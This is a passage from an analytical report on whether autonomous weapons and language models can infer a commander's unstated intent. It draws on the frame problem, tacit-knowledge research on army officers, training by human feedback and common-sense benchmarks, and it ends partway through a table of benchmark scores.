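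- A river gauge 12 km upstream has risen 40 cm since midnight. The ford is now too deep for vehicles, and the brigade has no other way across.
- A military police post 8 km to the east has run out of blankets. Several hundred people are walking towards the bridge.

None of the three reports mentions the bridge, so searching for the word would miss them and return a traffic count from last week. Selecting every report from within 5 km would also miss all three, and widening the radius to 20 km would bring in most of the hundred. Selecting reports from the brigade might catch the one about the transporter, but it would also include the ration count and leave out the reports about the river and the refugees.

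The commander could instead ask for anything that affects when, where or whether the brigade crosses. This rule covers the transporter and the river, but not the refugees. To apply it, the machine must already be able to infer that a stuck transporter can hold up a brigade and that a rising river closes a ford. The rule therefore works only for a reader who could nearly have managed without it, as does the catch-all clause at the end of a list of exceptions.

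A computer could also examine all hundred reports quickly. This is an advantage over a tired lieutenant, and it removes the part of the problem that comes from having too many messages. But the gauge reading matters only when combined with the facts that there is a ford and that the brigade might use it. A hundred reports make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, not counting combinations with information the machine already has stored. Chow notes that, for beliefs in general, checking how each one bears on the others takes far more computation than checking them singly.

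Also, nobody can say that exactly three reports mattered except in hindsight or in a made-up example. If the brigade had been ordered to cross at dusk the next day, the transporter would have been irrelevant. If the unit's task had been to destroy the bridge at 0600, the blankets would have mattered most, because people would have been on the bridge.

### Dreyfus's regress

Relevance seems to depend on context, so a machine might first recognise what sort of situation it is in and then look for whatever matters in situations of that sort. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of artificial intelligence, argued that the machine would face the same problem in recognising the situation. In a passage quoted in the Stanford entry, he says that a machine can recognise a context only by features it has already selected as relevant and interpreted in a broader context, and so it faces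 "a regress of contexts".

At the bridge, the regress might start with the brigade's radio going quiet at 0400. If the brigade is concealing its approach, the unit should expect the silence. If the enemy has ambushed the column, the silence is the most important event of the night. To decide between these, the unit needs to know whether the division is trying to surprise the enemy. The friendly artillery has been silent too, which suggests that it is. But that is evidence only if the artillery would otherwise be firing at this hour, which depends on how much ammunition it has and what the enemy did yesterday. The unit can interpret each clue only if it understands the situation, and it has to work out the situation from other clues.

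But lieutenants do decide what a silent radio means, sometimes correctly, so either the regress stops somewhere or people decide without entering it. Dreyfus took the second view. He thought that to someone familiar with a situation, some things already stand out as mattering, so people do not pick out neutral facts and then work out what they mean. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, reports that Dreyfus traced the problem partly to the assumption that internal representations of the world guide intelligent behaviour. According to the Stanford entry, Dreyfus does not explain how familiarity lets a person work out what is relevant when something new happens, which is the case that matters for intent.

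Chow's remarks on Fodor suggest how the regress could stop. Fodor similarly argued that an agent using a rule of thumb must first choose which rule to use, which takes another rule, and so on. Chow answers that a few surface features of a situation might trigger the rule of thumb without any choosing, or that the rule might be built into the way the agent works. Such a mechanism will sometimes misfire, but it doesn't need a further context to get started. I think the same answer works against Dreyfus's regress. He shows that recognising a context cannot consist entirely of applying rules to facts already chosen as relevant, but some mechanism might still respond directly to a pattern, and do so well enough.

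As with the 0600 deadline, an enemy who learns the pattern can exploit it, for example by jamming the radio on a night when the guns are quiet.

### The ethical governor

Klincewicz used the relevance problem to criticize a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that autonomous weapons could behave better than soldiers because they do not panic, tire or take revenge. Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each intended use of force against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Other parts of the system supply it with evidence about civilians, likely damage and military necessity. The governor allows the weapon to fire if the evidence meets all the conditions, and stops it if firing would breach a constraint.

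Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, objects that this assumes the hardest part of the work is already done. Before the governor can apply constraints to evidence, something must determine which facts are evidence for what. He quotes one of Arkin's simulated missions, in which a drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack, with a hospital just to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The governor finds that the constraint "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies and weighs the attack against the rules. Whoever wrote the scenario had already picked out the hospital, the building and the taxi as relevant.

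Suppose, to extend the example, that the convoy has slowed because it is bringing wounded to the hospital, or that the taxi is there to collect a patient about to walk out. A governor that lacked those facts, or any link between them and its constraints, would approve the attack as lawful, and its logic would be valid, as R1's was about the wagon.

Klincewicz concludes that if such a weapon examines every potentially lethal consequence before it acts, it will sit idle like R1D1 and R2D1, but if it acts without examining them, it will be rash like R1 and may kill people it should not. Arkin does not claim to have solved this problem, and Klincewicz credits him for listing the assessment of military necessity in the field among the abilities unlikely to arrive soon.

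The dilemma is a convincing objection to Arkin's governor, understood as a set of conditions and constraints. But it doesn't cover a weapon that uses an imperfect method to choose some of the consequences to examine. Klincewicz allows for this possibility when he discusses software that solves the problem approximately. The question is then how often the weapon chooses badly, and we can't answer that with a story about robots or an analysis of Arkin's design.

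Klincewicz also contrasts the machines with human soldiers, who "at least know when to stop thinking". This claim fits poorly with Shattuck's company commanders, some of whom froze like R2D1, while others, like R1, overlooked things.

He also argues in his paper that software complex enough to judge relevance will have bugs for hackers to exploit. This argument is about security and would apply even to a machine that judged relevance perfectly.

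### Good enough

The most common objection to Fodor is that people also miss what is relevant, and Dennett had already made part of it. He wrote that clever people regularly overlook large flaws in their plans that seem obvious afterwards. They may stay out of trouble less by foresight than by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go. A machine could do both. The unit could ask every ten minutes whether the brigade is still coming, and would then learn of the delay without understanding the report about the transporter.

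Fodor claims that consulting all of one's beliefs is the only guaranteed way to judge relevance. The philosopher Richard Samuels replies, in a passage that Chow quotes, that "guarantees are beside the point". Nobody has shown that people always judge relevance correctly. Steven Pinker argues in *So how does the mind work* that Fodor takes his standard from what the scientific community has achieved over millennia, which is very different from common sense. Nobody before Newton saw that the way things fall on earth bears on how the planets move. The gap between people and computers may look so large partly because Fodor credits ordinary people with what scientists like Newton achieved.

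On this view, an agent only has to use its limited time sensibly to be rational. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, called one version of this *satisficing*, in which an agent sets a standard and stops searching once something meets it.

Fodor's answer is that an agent that limits its search still has to decide where the limit should fall. In Chow's example, an agent considers only the top three items on its grocery list, whatever the task. It would never run out of time, but it would be useless for any task except shopping. The unit at the bridge could read only the three latest reports, which would be just as quick and no better. Satisficing leaves the same problem, because the agent still needs to know what counts as good enough, which is most of the difficulty in judging relevance. Successful programs don't refute Fodor either. He thought their programmers decided case by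 case which facts to include, and he called those decisions "unsystematic and unprincipled".

Chow thinks some of Fodor's arguments against rules of thumb are poor, but he accepts this one. He denies the premise that made it seem fatal, which is that people solve the problem of making sure they have considered what is relevant. Usually they do not even try, and rely instead on how their knowledge is organised. If you want to find out about Sherlock Holmes from a bookcase of hundreds of books, you will do well if the books are ordered by author or genre and badly if they were shelved at random, however good your search method. Human memory evidently has some such order, so a few quick search habits turn up useful things much of the time. Chow does not claim to know what the order is.

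His account also fits the bridge example. An officer who has waited for late columns before stores "broken-down transporter" close to "we'll be here until eight" in memory. A machine that stores vehicles in one place and timetables in another has the same facts but can't quickly get from one to the other.

Chow adds a reason to be less confident in either of them. When the stakes are high, as in science, people stop trusting whatever comes to mind and look for what they may have missed, which takes teams and a lot of time. The stakes in war are also high, but the platoon at the bridge has only a few hours and no team to do this.

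### Do neural networks face the problem?

Dennett's robots reason over stored sentences. Samuels's *Classical Computational Models* describes this type of system, which holds symbols, combines them by rules of grammar, and transforms them step by step according to their form, much as a child does long division with written numerals. The robots get stuck because their knowledge is a long list of separate items and they have to draw conclusions from it one after another. Training a neural network sets the strengths of the connections between its units, and its knowledge lies in those strengths rather than in a list.

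Terence Horgan and John Tienson are usually cited for the view that only the older kind of machine has this problem. Klincewicz cites them to suggest that models which compute by association might not face it in the same way. But in 2015 he thought that sophisticated programs of this kind had yet to be developed, and he set machine learning aside. Most of his argument therefore concerns designs in which people write the rules of selection, or a great many special search procedures, by hand.

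Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, took the other side. They granted that spreading knowledge across a network looked promising, but doubted that a network could hold large amounts of complexly structured information, or that the small models then in use would scale up. They concluded that the problem is "no less serious" for networks than for the older systems. Much of their case rested on the prediction that networks would not scale, which has held up poorly. Language models now handle long documents and large computer programs, both of which are complexly structured information.

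Samuels' objection applies at any size. In *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010) he argues that some versions of the problem trouble only people who overrate human abilities or misunderstand what a symbolic theory of mind is committed to. Others are hard research questions that any satisfactory account of thinking has to answer. If so, moving from sentences to networks changes what an answer would look like but does not remove the questions.

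Language models deal with one of the two problems that Chow separates, but not necessarily the other. A model does a set amount of computation on its input for each word it produces, so it cannot freeze like R2D1 while it decides what to ignore. All hundred reports can go in together, and training determines how much each one affects the output. This limits the computation, but it does not guarantee that the river gauge will affect the output more than the ration count. Researchers can measure how often current models get this wrong.

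Hamlet's problem also arises in the many recent models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Some models also search through files or send queries on their own. A model has to stop at some point, and it has to identify the ford as something to look for before it can look it up.

### An impossibility or a difficulty

The third premise is true as it stands. No rule a commander could write beforehand would pick out the transporter, the river and the blankets on this night and the right reports on every other night. It is also impossible, or nearly so, for an agent with limited time to be certain that it has missed nothing relevant. Chow regards that problem as unsolvable in practice, but lieutenants cannot solve it either, and armies still give them orders that state a purpose.

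Fodor's stronger claim, that no computer could judge relevance as well as people do, does not follow. His argument assumes that people judge relevance better than they actually do, and that reasonable judgement requires surveying everything an agent believes. The remaining difficulty is that a machine must pick out the right facts often enough without a rule that defines them. People manage this to some extent, but nobody has explained how.

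For a weapon like Arkin's, the difficulty is nearly insurmountable outside a narrow task, because the designers write the conditions by hand and so have to select what is relevant in advance. A learned model might pick up the habit of selecting well during training. Philosophy cannot settle whether it does, but one could test it by giving a lieutenant and a machine the same order and the same hundred reports, and recording which reports changed what each of them did. The combination of reports would have to be new to both, since the machine could otherwise do well by having already seen the answer.

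## Knowledge that soldiers use but cannot write down

A lieutenant who sees at once that a broken-down transporter will make the brigade late may be unable to explain how she saw it. The argument's fourth premise is that officers understand an intent partly through tacit knowledge of this kind, so they cannot put that knowledge into an order or a program. Soldiers certainly have some tacit knowledge, but people use the word "tacit" for several different things, some of which a commander could easily write down.

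### Polanyi and Ryle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up the idea of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that you can pick out a friend's face among thousands but usually can't explain how. The police partly get round this by showing a witness many pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which the witness picks the ones that match. Polanyi argued that the witness must still know how to match a remembered nose to a pictured one, and can't explain that either.

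Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He rejected the idea that a skilled person silently consults a rule before each intelligent act. Choosing the right rule is itself an intelligent act, he argued, so it would require consulting another rule first, and nobody would ever begin. Fodor later made a similar objection to rules of thumb. An officer who knows the doctrine by heart still has to know when it applies, and adding doctrine about when to apply it leaves her with the same problem.

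Polanyi claims that people cannot fully describe some of their skills, while Ryle claims that knowing a description of a skill is not enough to have it. A coach may describe a good shot in great detail, which counts against Polanyi in that case, but a pupil who has memorised the description may still miss, as Ryle would expect. Ryle's regress does not arise for a computer, because a computer runs its program without consulting it. A machine built from hand-written rules still faces Polanyi's difficulty, because somebody must be able to describe the skill well enough to program it.

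### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, came to the subject in the early 1970s by studying physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from published articles alone. They needed contact with someone who had built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he distinguished three reasons why knowledge stays unspoken.

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or assume that everyone has it, or not realise that the other person lacks it.
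- *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. A physicist can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but no rider can use the formula, because people cannot calculate fast enough while riding. A machine might.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people get it by living there. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes a sense of what drivers in that city expect and what a glance from one of them means. Collins thought that nobody knew how to build a machine that could acquire this kind.

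Most of what the bridge order leaves out is relational. The commander could add three sentences saying that the bridge must stay usable, that she pads her timings by an hour, and that engineers will arrive early. She leaves them out because she assumes her lieutenant knows these things, or because they did not occur to her.

Some of the skill at the bridge is somatic. An experienced driver may feel through his seat that the deck is moving more than it should, and a sentry may tell tracked vehicles from lorries by their sound. The uncrewed unit lacks these skills, but a strain gauge or a microphone with suitable software could do the same work.

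The refugees are the hard case. To halt a frightened crowd at 0300 without hurting anyone, a soldier has to judge who speaks for the group, how close is threatening, whether people here read a raised palm as "stop", and whether a man running forward is attacking or looking for his child. The lieutenant also needs a feel for how far she can depart from an order before her own army treats it as disobedience. Collins would call this knowledge collective. The unit is an outsider to both the army and the village, and a lieutenant serving abroad is partly an outsider too.

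The fourth premise therefore applies to less knowledge than it seems to, although this helps the commander only a little. She can state any relational item once somebody asks about it, but she cannot state them all beforehand, for the same reasons that she cannot list every exception.

### Suchman's photocopier

Even an order that left nothing out would need a reader who could match it to the ground. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in help system, and described the results in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). The system held a plan of the steps for each job and inferred which step the users had reached from the few things it could detect, such as a pressed button or a closed cover.

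The users had to discover what each instruction meant on the machine in front of them, including which part a word referred to and whether what had just happened was the intended result. Sometimes the system registered a wrong action as the right one and displayed the next instruction, and nobody noticed the mistake until later. Suchman concluded that people use a plan to orient themselves, but that it does not determine what they do. Her example is a canoeist's plan for running rapids, which gets the canoe into a good position at the top but does not steer it through the water.

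Somebody at the bridge has to decide whether the brigade "has crossed" if its last truck is stuck on the ramp with a flat tyre. The commander also has the copier's problem. If her display shows only the unit's position and whether it is under attack, she cannot tell a unit that has turned away the friendly engineers from one that is doing its job.

Suchman watched only a few people use one machine, so her conclusion rests more on her reasoning than on the size of her sample. Her users often filled the gap by looking, trying something and correcting it, which requires no store of hidden knowledge. So a machine that could see the truck on the ramp would need less background knowledge than one that had only the clock.

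### What 81 officers could put into words

In the 1990s, psychologists at Yale worked with the US Military Academy and the Army Research Institute to find out what successful officers know that nobody teaches them. Their work is the largest body of evidence on soldiers' tacit knowledge that this report discusses, and it complicates the fourth premise.

Horvath, Forsythe and colleagues (1994), in *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, interviewed 81 officers: 30 platoon leaders, 32 company commanders and 19 battalion commanders. Interviewers asked each officer for a story about an experience that had taught them something about leadership, rather than official theory or technical procedure. Some officers told a story and stated its lesson. Others felt sure they had learned something but could not say what, even after follow-up questions.

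One battalion commander described company commanders who were so keen to earn top ratings that they took on jobs their units couldn't handle. One had worked his unit overtime for two weeks on a task that would have taken two days with the battalion's help. The researchers turned the story into a rule. If company commanders badly want to succeed, tend to take on too much and are reluctant to ask for help, their battalion commander should require them to assess their resources before accepting a mission, because the assessment should show whether the unit can cope. The interviews yielded 174 such items. Identifying and coding them took about 200 hours, or more than an hour each, on top of the interviews.

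The project was able to put a large amount of what it called tacit knowledge into words because it used the term differently from Polanyi. For Horvath and colleagues, tacit knowledge guides action, helps people reach goals they care about, and is acquired with little help from others. This definition allows for knowledge that can be stated. They remark that when someone teaches tacit knowledge "it may cease to be tacit", which is true of Collins's relational kind but makes little sense for his other kinds.

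The written rules also depend on abilities that they do not describe. Horvath and colleagues illustrate the format with a rule to delay bad news if it is Monday morning, rain stopped the boss's golf the day before, and his staff seem to be "walking on eggs". Only someone who knows the office can tell when its staff are walking on eggs. Hedlund, Sternberg and colleagues (1999), in *Tacit Knowledge for Military Leaders*, give another rule for when the boss does something in public "that you perceive is wrong or inappropriate". They call this knowledge "knowing how", Ryle's phrase, but they write it as a set of rules, and Ryle argued that having the rules is not enough.

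The interviews show that, when asked patiently, officers can tell more than they usually do. They cannot show how much knowledge stayed unspoken, because an officer who could not state a lesson contributed no item.

### How the tests worked and what they predicted

The researchers then built a test for each of the three levels of command. They asked officers to rate the interview items, kept those that best separated experienced officers from novices, and turned each into a short scenario with several possible responses. Officers taking the test rated each response from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good). In one scenario, a company commander has a superior who takes out his anger on whoever brings bad news. The options include telling him as little as possible, keeping him over-informed, and always bringing a solution with each problem. Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues (1998) gave the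 tests to officers in 44 battalions at six army posts, as they report in *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*.

The questions had no answer key to look up, so the researchers gave them to officers whom the army had singled out through performance ratings and promotion, and used the average rating these experts gave each option as the key. They squared the difference between an officer's rating and the experts' average, and gave less weight to options on which the experts disagreed. They also adjusted for officers who used more of the scale than others. A low total meant that the officer judged the situations much as the experts did.

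The 562 officers who gave complete answers were 368 platoon leaders, 163 company commanders and 31 battalion commanders. They also took a test of verbal reasoning and a tacit-knowledge test for civilian managers, and they rated one another's leadership. The table gives the correlation between test scores and ratings of overall leadership, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The signs are flipped so that a positive figure means that officers who answered more like the experts got better ratings.

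| Officers tested | Rated by superiors | Rated by peers | Rated by subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon leaders | 0.14 | 0.08, within chance | Not collected |
| Company commanders | Within chance | 0.19 | Within chance |
| Battalion commanders | 0.42 | Not collected | About 0 |

The correlations of 0.14 and 0.19 are weak, accounting for about 2% and nearly 4% of the variation in ratings. The correlation of 0.42 is much larger, but it comes from only 24 battalion commanders, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.70. For company commanders, a subset of questions on managing the boss did predict superiors' ratings (0.17), and another on motivating subordinates predicted how subordinates rated the commanders' work on tasks (0.15). The researchers found these subsets by looking for patterns in the same data, so they need a second sample to confirm the results.

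The tacit-knowledge test did better than its rivals. It helped predict platoon leaders' and company commanders' ratings even after the researchers controlled for verbal reasoning and the managers' test. Among company commanders, higher verbal scores went with lower ratings from peers and subordinates. Months in the job predicted neither test scores nor ratings, which fits Shattuck's result on time served.

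Hedlund and colleagues concede the test's main weakness, which is that the experts who supplied the scoring key were officers whose superiors had rated them highly. It is therefore "not surprising" that officers who answered like them also got high ratings from their own superiors. The test may partly measure how well an officer has absorbed the views of the people who get promoted. On some questions, officers who answered more like the experts got worse ratings.

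The study covered only knowledge about leading people and deliberately left out tactics and technical skill. The researchers also dropped some questions because nearly every officer seemed to know the answer, so the knowledge no longer counted as tacit by their definition. But a commander who leaves something out of an order is relying on what nearly every officer knows. The tests measure differences between officers, so we can learn little from them about the shared knowledge that implicit intent depends on.

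Their scoring method is still useful for the argument about machines. Officers could rate two responses even when they could not explain why one was better, and the scoring key is only an average of such ratings. It contains no explanation of why bringing a solution along with the bad news is a good idea. So people can record and score good judgement without first putting it into rules. Hedlund and colleagues suggested using the same method for tactical decisions.

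### The claim that moral judgement cannot be codified

The fourth premise matters most when the unstated knowledge concerns whom to kill. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, oppose autonomous weapons partly on this ground. In outline, they argue that a soldier needs moral judgement, that no list of rules can capture it, and that a machine can only follow the rules in its program. They conclude that the machine will make moral mistakes that a good soldier would not. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains that the first step rests on the demand that soldiers be able to appreciate moral reasons and act on them.

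The second step has support from both sceptics and defenders of moral theory. Some philosophers, such as Jonathan Dancy, doubt that general moral principles are much use at all. Purves and colleagues also quote John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian who accepted that nobody can write rules of conduct that need no exceptions, and writers in Kant's tradition, who grant that it takes judgement to see which principle a situation calls for.

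The third step is weak because it uses "rule" in a different sense. The rules that moral philosophers find inadequate are about lying, promises, civilians and harm. A computer follows rules for manipulating numbers. In a trained neural network, those rules are long chains of multiplication and addition, and none of them is about civilians. Nobody can write a satisfactory moral code, which is a good reason to distrust a weapon like Arkin's, whose governor contains one. But it does not follow that no arithmetic could produce the decisions of a person with good judgement. Computers recognise faces, although nobody can write down rules for recognising a friend's face in terms of noses and mouths.

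A defender could reply that morality is different, because what matters shifts from case to case without any pattern a machine could pick up. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered a claim of this kind in 2000, in a debate unrelated to weapons. People learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, which would be a mystery if the cases had nothing in common. So there must be some pattern, even if no one can state it briefly. This does not show that a machine could find the pattern, but it removes one reason for thinking there is none.

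The argument could also apply to machines that aren't weapons. A driverless car must sometimes choose between risks to different people, and if that choice also requires uncodified judgement, the objection covers cars too. Purves and colleagues hope their argument can avoid this result, and they don't claim that it supports an absolute ban on autonomous weapons. They allow that such weapons might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than soldiers, and that this could outweigh the objection.

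Their second objection does not depend on rules. They argue that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for moral reasons, and they compare it to a sociopathic soldier who behaves well without caring about anyone. This objection is about the machine's motives, so even if it is right, it would not stop the machine from doing what its commander would have wanted.

### The girl with the goats

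*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes a limit that no order had stated. Scharre was in a US Army Ranger sniper team watching for Taliban fighters on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. At sunrise the team found it was badly exposed. A girl of five or six came out from a village with a couple of goats and walked in a long loop around the team, and the soldiers later realised she had been reporting on them by radio. Some fighters arrived soon after, and following a gunfight the team eventually had to leave.

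Afterwards the soldiers discussed what to do if it happened again, and thought they might stop the person and search for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl, though Scharre believes the laws of war would have allowed it because she was scouting for the enemy. He says a machine programmed to comply with those laws "would have killed this little girl".

That conclusion assumes the machine also had an instruction to attack every lawful target, like the one about convoys in Arkin's simulation. The laws of war permit some attacks without requiring them, so a machine that merely complied could also have held its fire. Scharre's reading of the law is open to question too. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2009 that soldiers should use no more force than they need even against people they may lawfully attack, although not every government accepts this.

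Scharre's story of the girl scouting for the Taliban is still a good example of implicit intent. The soldiers never considered shooting her. In hindsight, the limit is easy to state: don't shoot small children, even if they are scouting. In Collins's terms this knowledge is relational, and a careful programmer could add it. But Scharre calls the girl's case relatively simple, and the programmer would then have to consider a boy of fourteen with the same radio, and a grown man whom the Taliban had threatened into carrying one. Scharre's team shared a sense of who counts as a willing enemy, which nobody had given them as a rule.

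It is also one man's account of one team, told long afterwards. Soldiers in other wars have shot children, so people do not automatically bring the limit to a battlefield.

### Learning without being told

Tacit knowledge limits machines only if a machine cannot acquire what nobody can state. People can learn things that nobody has stated to them. Nobody told Scharre's team how to think about the girl. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described how an apprentice picks up the rules of a craft by watching a master at work, including rules that the master does not know he is following.

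In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the MIT economist David Autor noted the same opportunity for machines. He was explaining why computers had taken over bookkeeping but not cooking or cleaning. Programmers could automate a task only if they knew its rules, and nobody knows the rules for many everyday tasks. Machine learning offers a way round this, because programmers need only recognise a chair, not define one. They give a computer many pictures, some of them labelled as chairs, and it adjusts itself until its guesses are good. The army's expert ratings are labels of the same sort.

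So people may still be able to teach by example what nobody can write down, and the fourth premise does not support the fifth. Autor was cautious about how far the method would go. He reported that some researchers expected it to match people as the data grew, while others suspected that it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. He also mentioned the doubt that a picture may not show what a chair is for, which is what makes it a chair. This doubt applies even more to orders.

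The doubt is strongest for Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which he holds that people acquire by living in a community. A language model is trained on a great deal of what communities wrote but belongs to none of them. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether the knowledge appears in the writing. A transcript of the talk among Scharre's team would mention stopping and searching the girl but not shooting her. That omission alone is weak evidence that soldiers do not regard shooting a child as an option, since people leave most things out of any conversation, usually because they are irrelevant. It is hard to learn from records of planning what a commander would never want, which officers also tend to leave out of their written intent. It is probably easier to learn from what people write after someone has done it.

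## What learned models absorb from data

The argument's fifth premise is that a machine has only what people specify for it, or else learns too little of the rest. Arkin's governor has only what people specify. A language model has more, because it learns from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, nearly all of it by authors who weren't writing for a machine.

The strongest form of the reply to the fifth premise is that such a model gets the unstated part of an order largely from what other people have said and done, much as a lieutenant does, not that it understands war. The model has only read those people's writing, whereas the lieutenant has lived among them, but it has read far more than she has. The commander can also give the model the same maps, doctrine and reports as the lieutenant when the order arrives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's worker spares the vase by relying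 on law, custom and ordinary expectations. People often write about these, so a model that has learned from their writing could rely on them too.

### Guessing the next word

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The engineers had laid charges under the bridge, but half the brigade was still on the enemy's bank, so they left it standing." During training, the model receives everything up to and including "left it" and assigns a probability to every word that could come next, including "standing", "burning", "unguarded" and thousands of others. (Models actually work on fragments of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.)

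The program then computes the *loss*, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word the author wrote and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero if the model gave "standing" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. At p = 0.2 it is 1.61, and at p = 0.6 it is 0.51. The program works out how a tiny change to each of the model's internal weights would affect the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and goes on to the next word.

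Grammar can't raise the model's probability for "standing" from 0.2 to 0.6, because "burning" is just as grammatical. The probability can rise if the model connects soldiers on the enemy's bank with their need for a way back, and that need with what their own engineers would do. The sentence states neither connection. Suppose half of all such sentences describe a brigade that still has to cross and end in "standing", and the other half describe a brigade already over and end in "burning". A model that doesn't use the brigade's position can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the position and gives the right word 0.9 has an average loss of 0.11. So training favors a model that represents what the bridge is for, although nobody labelled the sentence with a purpose.

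Memorising the sentence would also reduce the loss, but only if the same sentence came up again. The connection between a stranded force and a bridge worth keeping helps predict text in memoirs, novels, news reports and engineering manuals. A model's weights cannot hold all the text it trains on, so training tends to favour connections that help in many places.

But a model gets the same loss however it arrives at a probability of 0.6. "Left it standing" is a stock phrase, so a model might predict it well because it is common, without using the information about the brigade. The loss also rewards predicting what people write, which is not always what a commander would want. In thrillers, for example, bridges tend to explode with people still on them.

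In small cases, researchers can check whether a model has built an internal record of something its training text never mentions. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on lists of legal moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. They then trained a second, small network to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. It got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when they used the same method on an untrained model. When they altered the record of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The experiment shows that learning to predict a sequence can produce an internal record of the situation behind it, though a board with 64 squares and fixed rules is far simpler than a brigade on the move.

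### Learning from ratings

A model trained only to continue text is bad at following orders. Given the bridge order, it might write a second order or a page of a memoir. Developers therefore train it further on people's judgements of its answers.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the standard method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote examples of good answers, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, which gives every answer a score r. They took the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The loss is again −log of the probability given to what the person chose. They then adjusted the language model to produce answers that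 score highly.

Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted their model to act on users' intentions. Much as Pigeau and McCann do, they distinguished explicit intentions, which are the instructions, from implicit ones, such as that the model tell the truth and do no harm, which users rarely ask for. Contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained to follow these intentions to those of an ordinary model with 175 billion.

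The method resembles the way the army's psychologists scored officers, since it records which answer is better without requiring anyone to say why. It also seems to matter a good deal for understanding what people imply. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Laura Ruis and colleagues (2023) tested models on indirect answers to questions. For example, someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?", the other person says "I wore gloves", and the model must decide whether this means yes or no. Most kinds of model did little better than guessing. Models trained on varied instructions with good answers did much better, and GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, came close to the human score of about 86%.

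Answering a yes-or-no question about gloves is very different from deciding what to do with refugees at 0300. The contractors who rate answers are not officers, and their rankings train a model to write what people in general like to read, which can differ from what one commander would want done.

### Tests of common sense

For some years, researchers hoped that a single kind of question would show whether a machine had the background knowledge that people leave unstated. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. For instance:

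- The truck could not cross the bridge because it was too heavy.
- The truck could not cross the bridge because it was too weak.

"It" means the truck in one sentence and the bridge in the other. Anyone who knows about trucks and bridges sees this at once, though the grammar doesn't show it. Levesque and his colleagues tried to write schemas that no program could solve by counting which words tend to appear together.

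The best program at a 2016 contest got 58% of the questions right. By 2019, language models with some extra training were getting about 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Levesque on the original proposal, declared the test beaten but said this had not shown that machines have common sense. Many of the schemas turned out to contain word associations that gave the answer away. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had already built a larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out such items. Their best model scored at most 79% on it, against 94% for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023.

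Word association explained some of the early success but probably not all of it, since scores kept rising after the researchers removed the easiest clues. The schemas can't test whether a model would take the truck's weight into account if no sentence mentioned it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, June 2025) presents a benchmark that comes closer to the relevance problem. It asked models to act as a city guide and listed ten things happening in the city, including a broken-down car on the street, free ice cream at a shopping mall, an apartment building that might collapse at any moment, and delayed trains. The model had to suggest a route to the library for a visitor and say which facts affected the route and which it could ignore. The same prompt then added that construction had closed the path by the café and that the visitor now wanted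 to go on to a museum by train.

A second task concerned the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how words come to refer to things in the world for a system that handles only symbols. Klincewicz had raised a version of this problem for weapons. Dennett's story assumes that "wagon" in R1's program refers to the right wagon, but we could not assume the same for an armed robot in a town. Oka described an imaginary object called a kluben, which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to invent a story about it, say what its emotions would be like, and explain how its warmth relates to its absorbing light.

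Oka ran 12 models, one of them in two versions, five times on each task without giving them examples. GPT-4o scored every answer out of ten on each of six criteria, such as picking out relevant information and adapting to the update.

| Model | City guide, out of 60 | Kluben, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
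| Phi 3 (small) | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (small) | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Phi 1 (small) | 0 | 0 |

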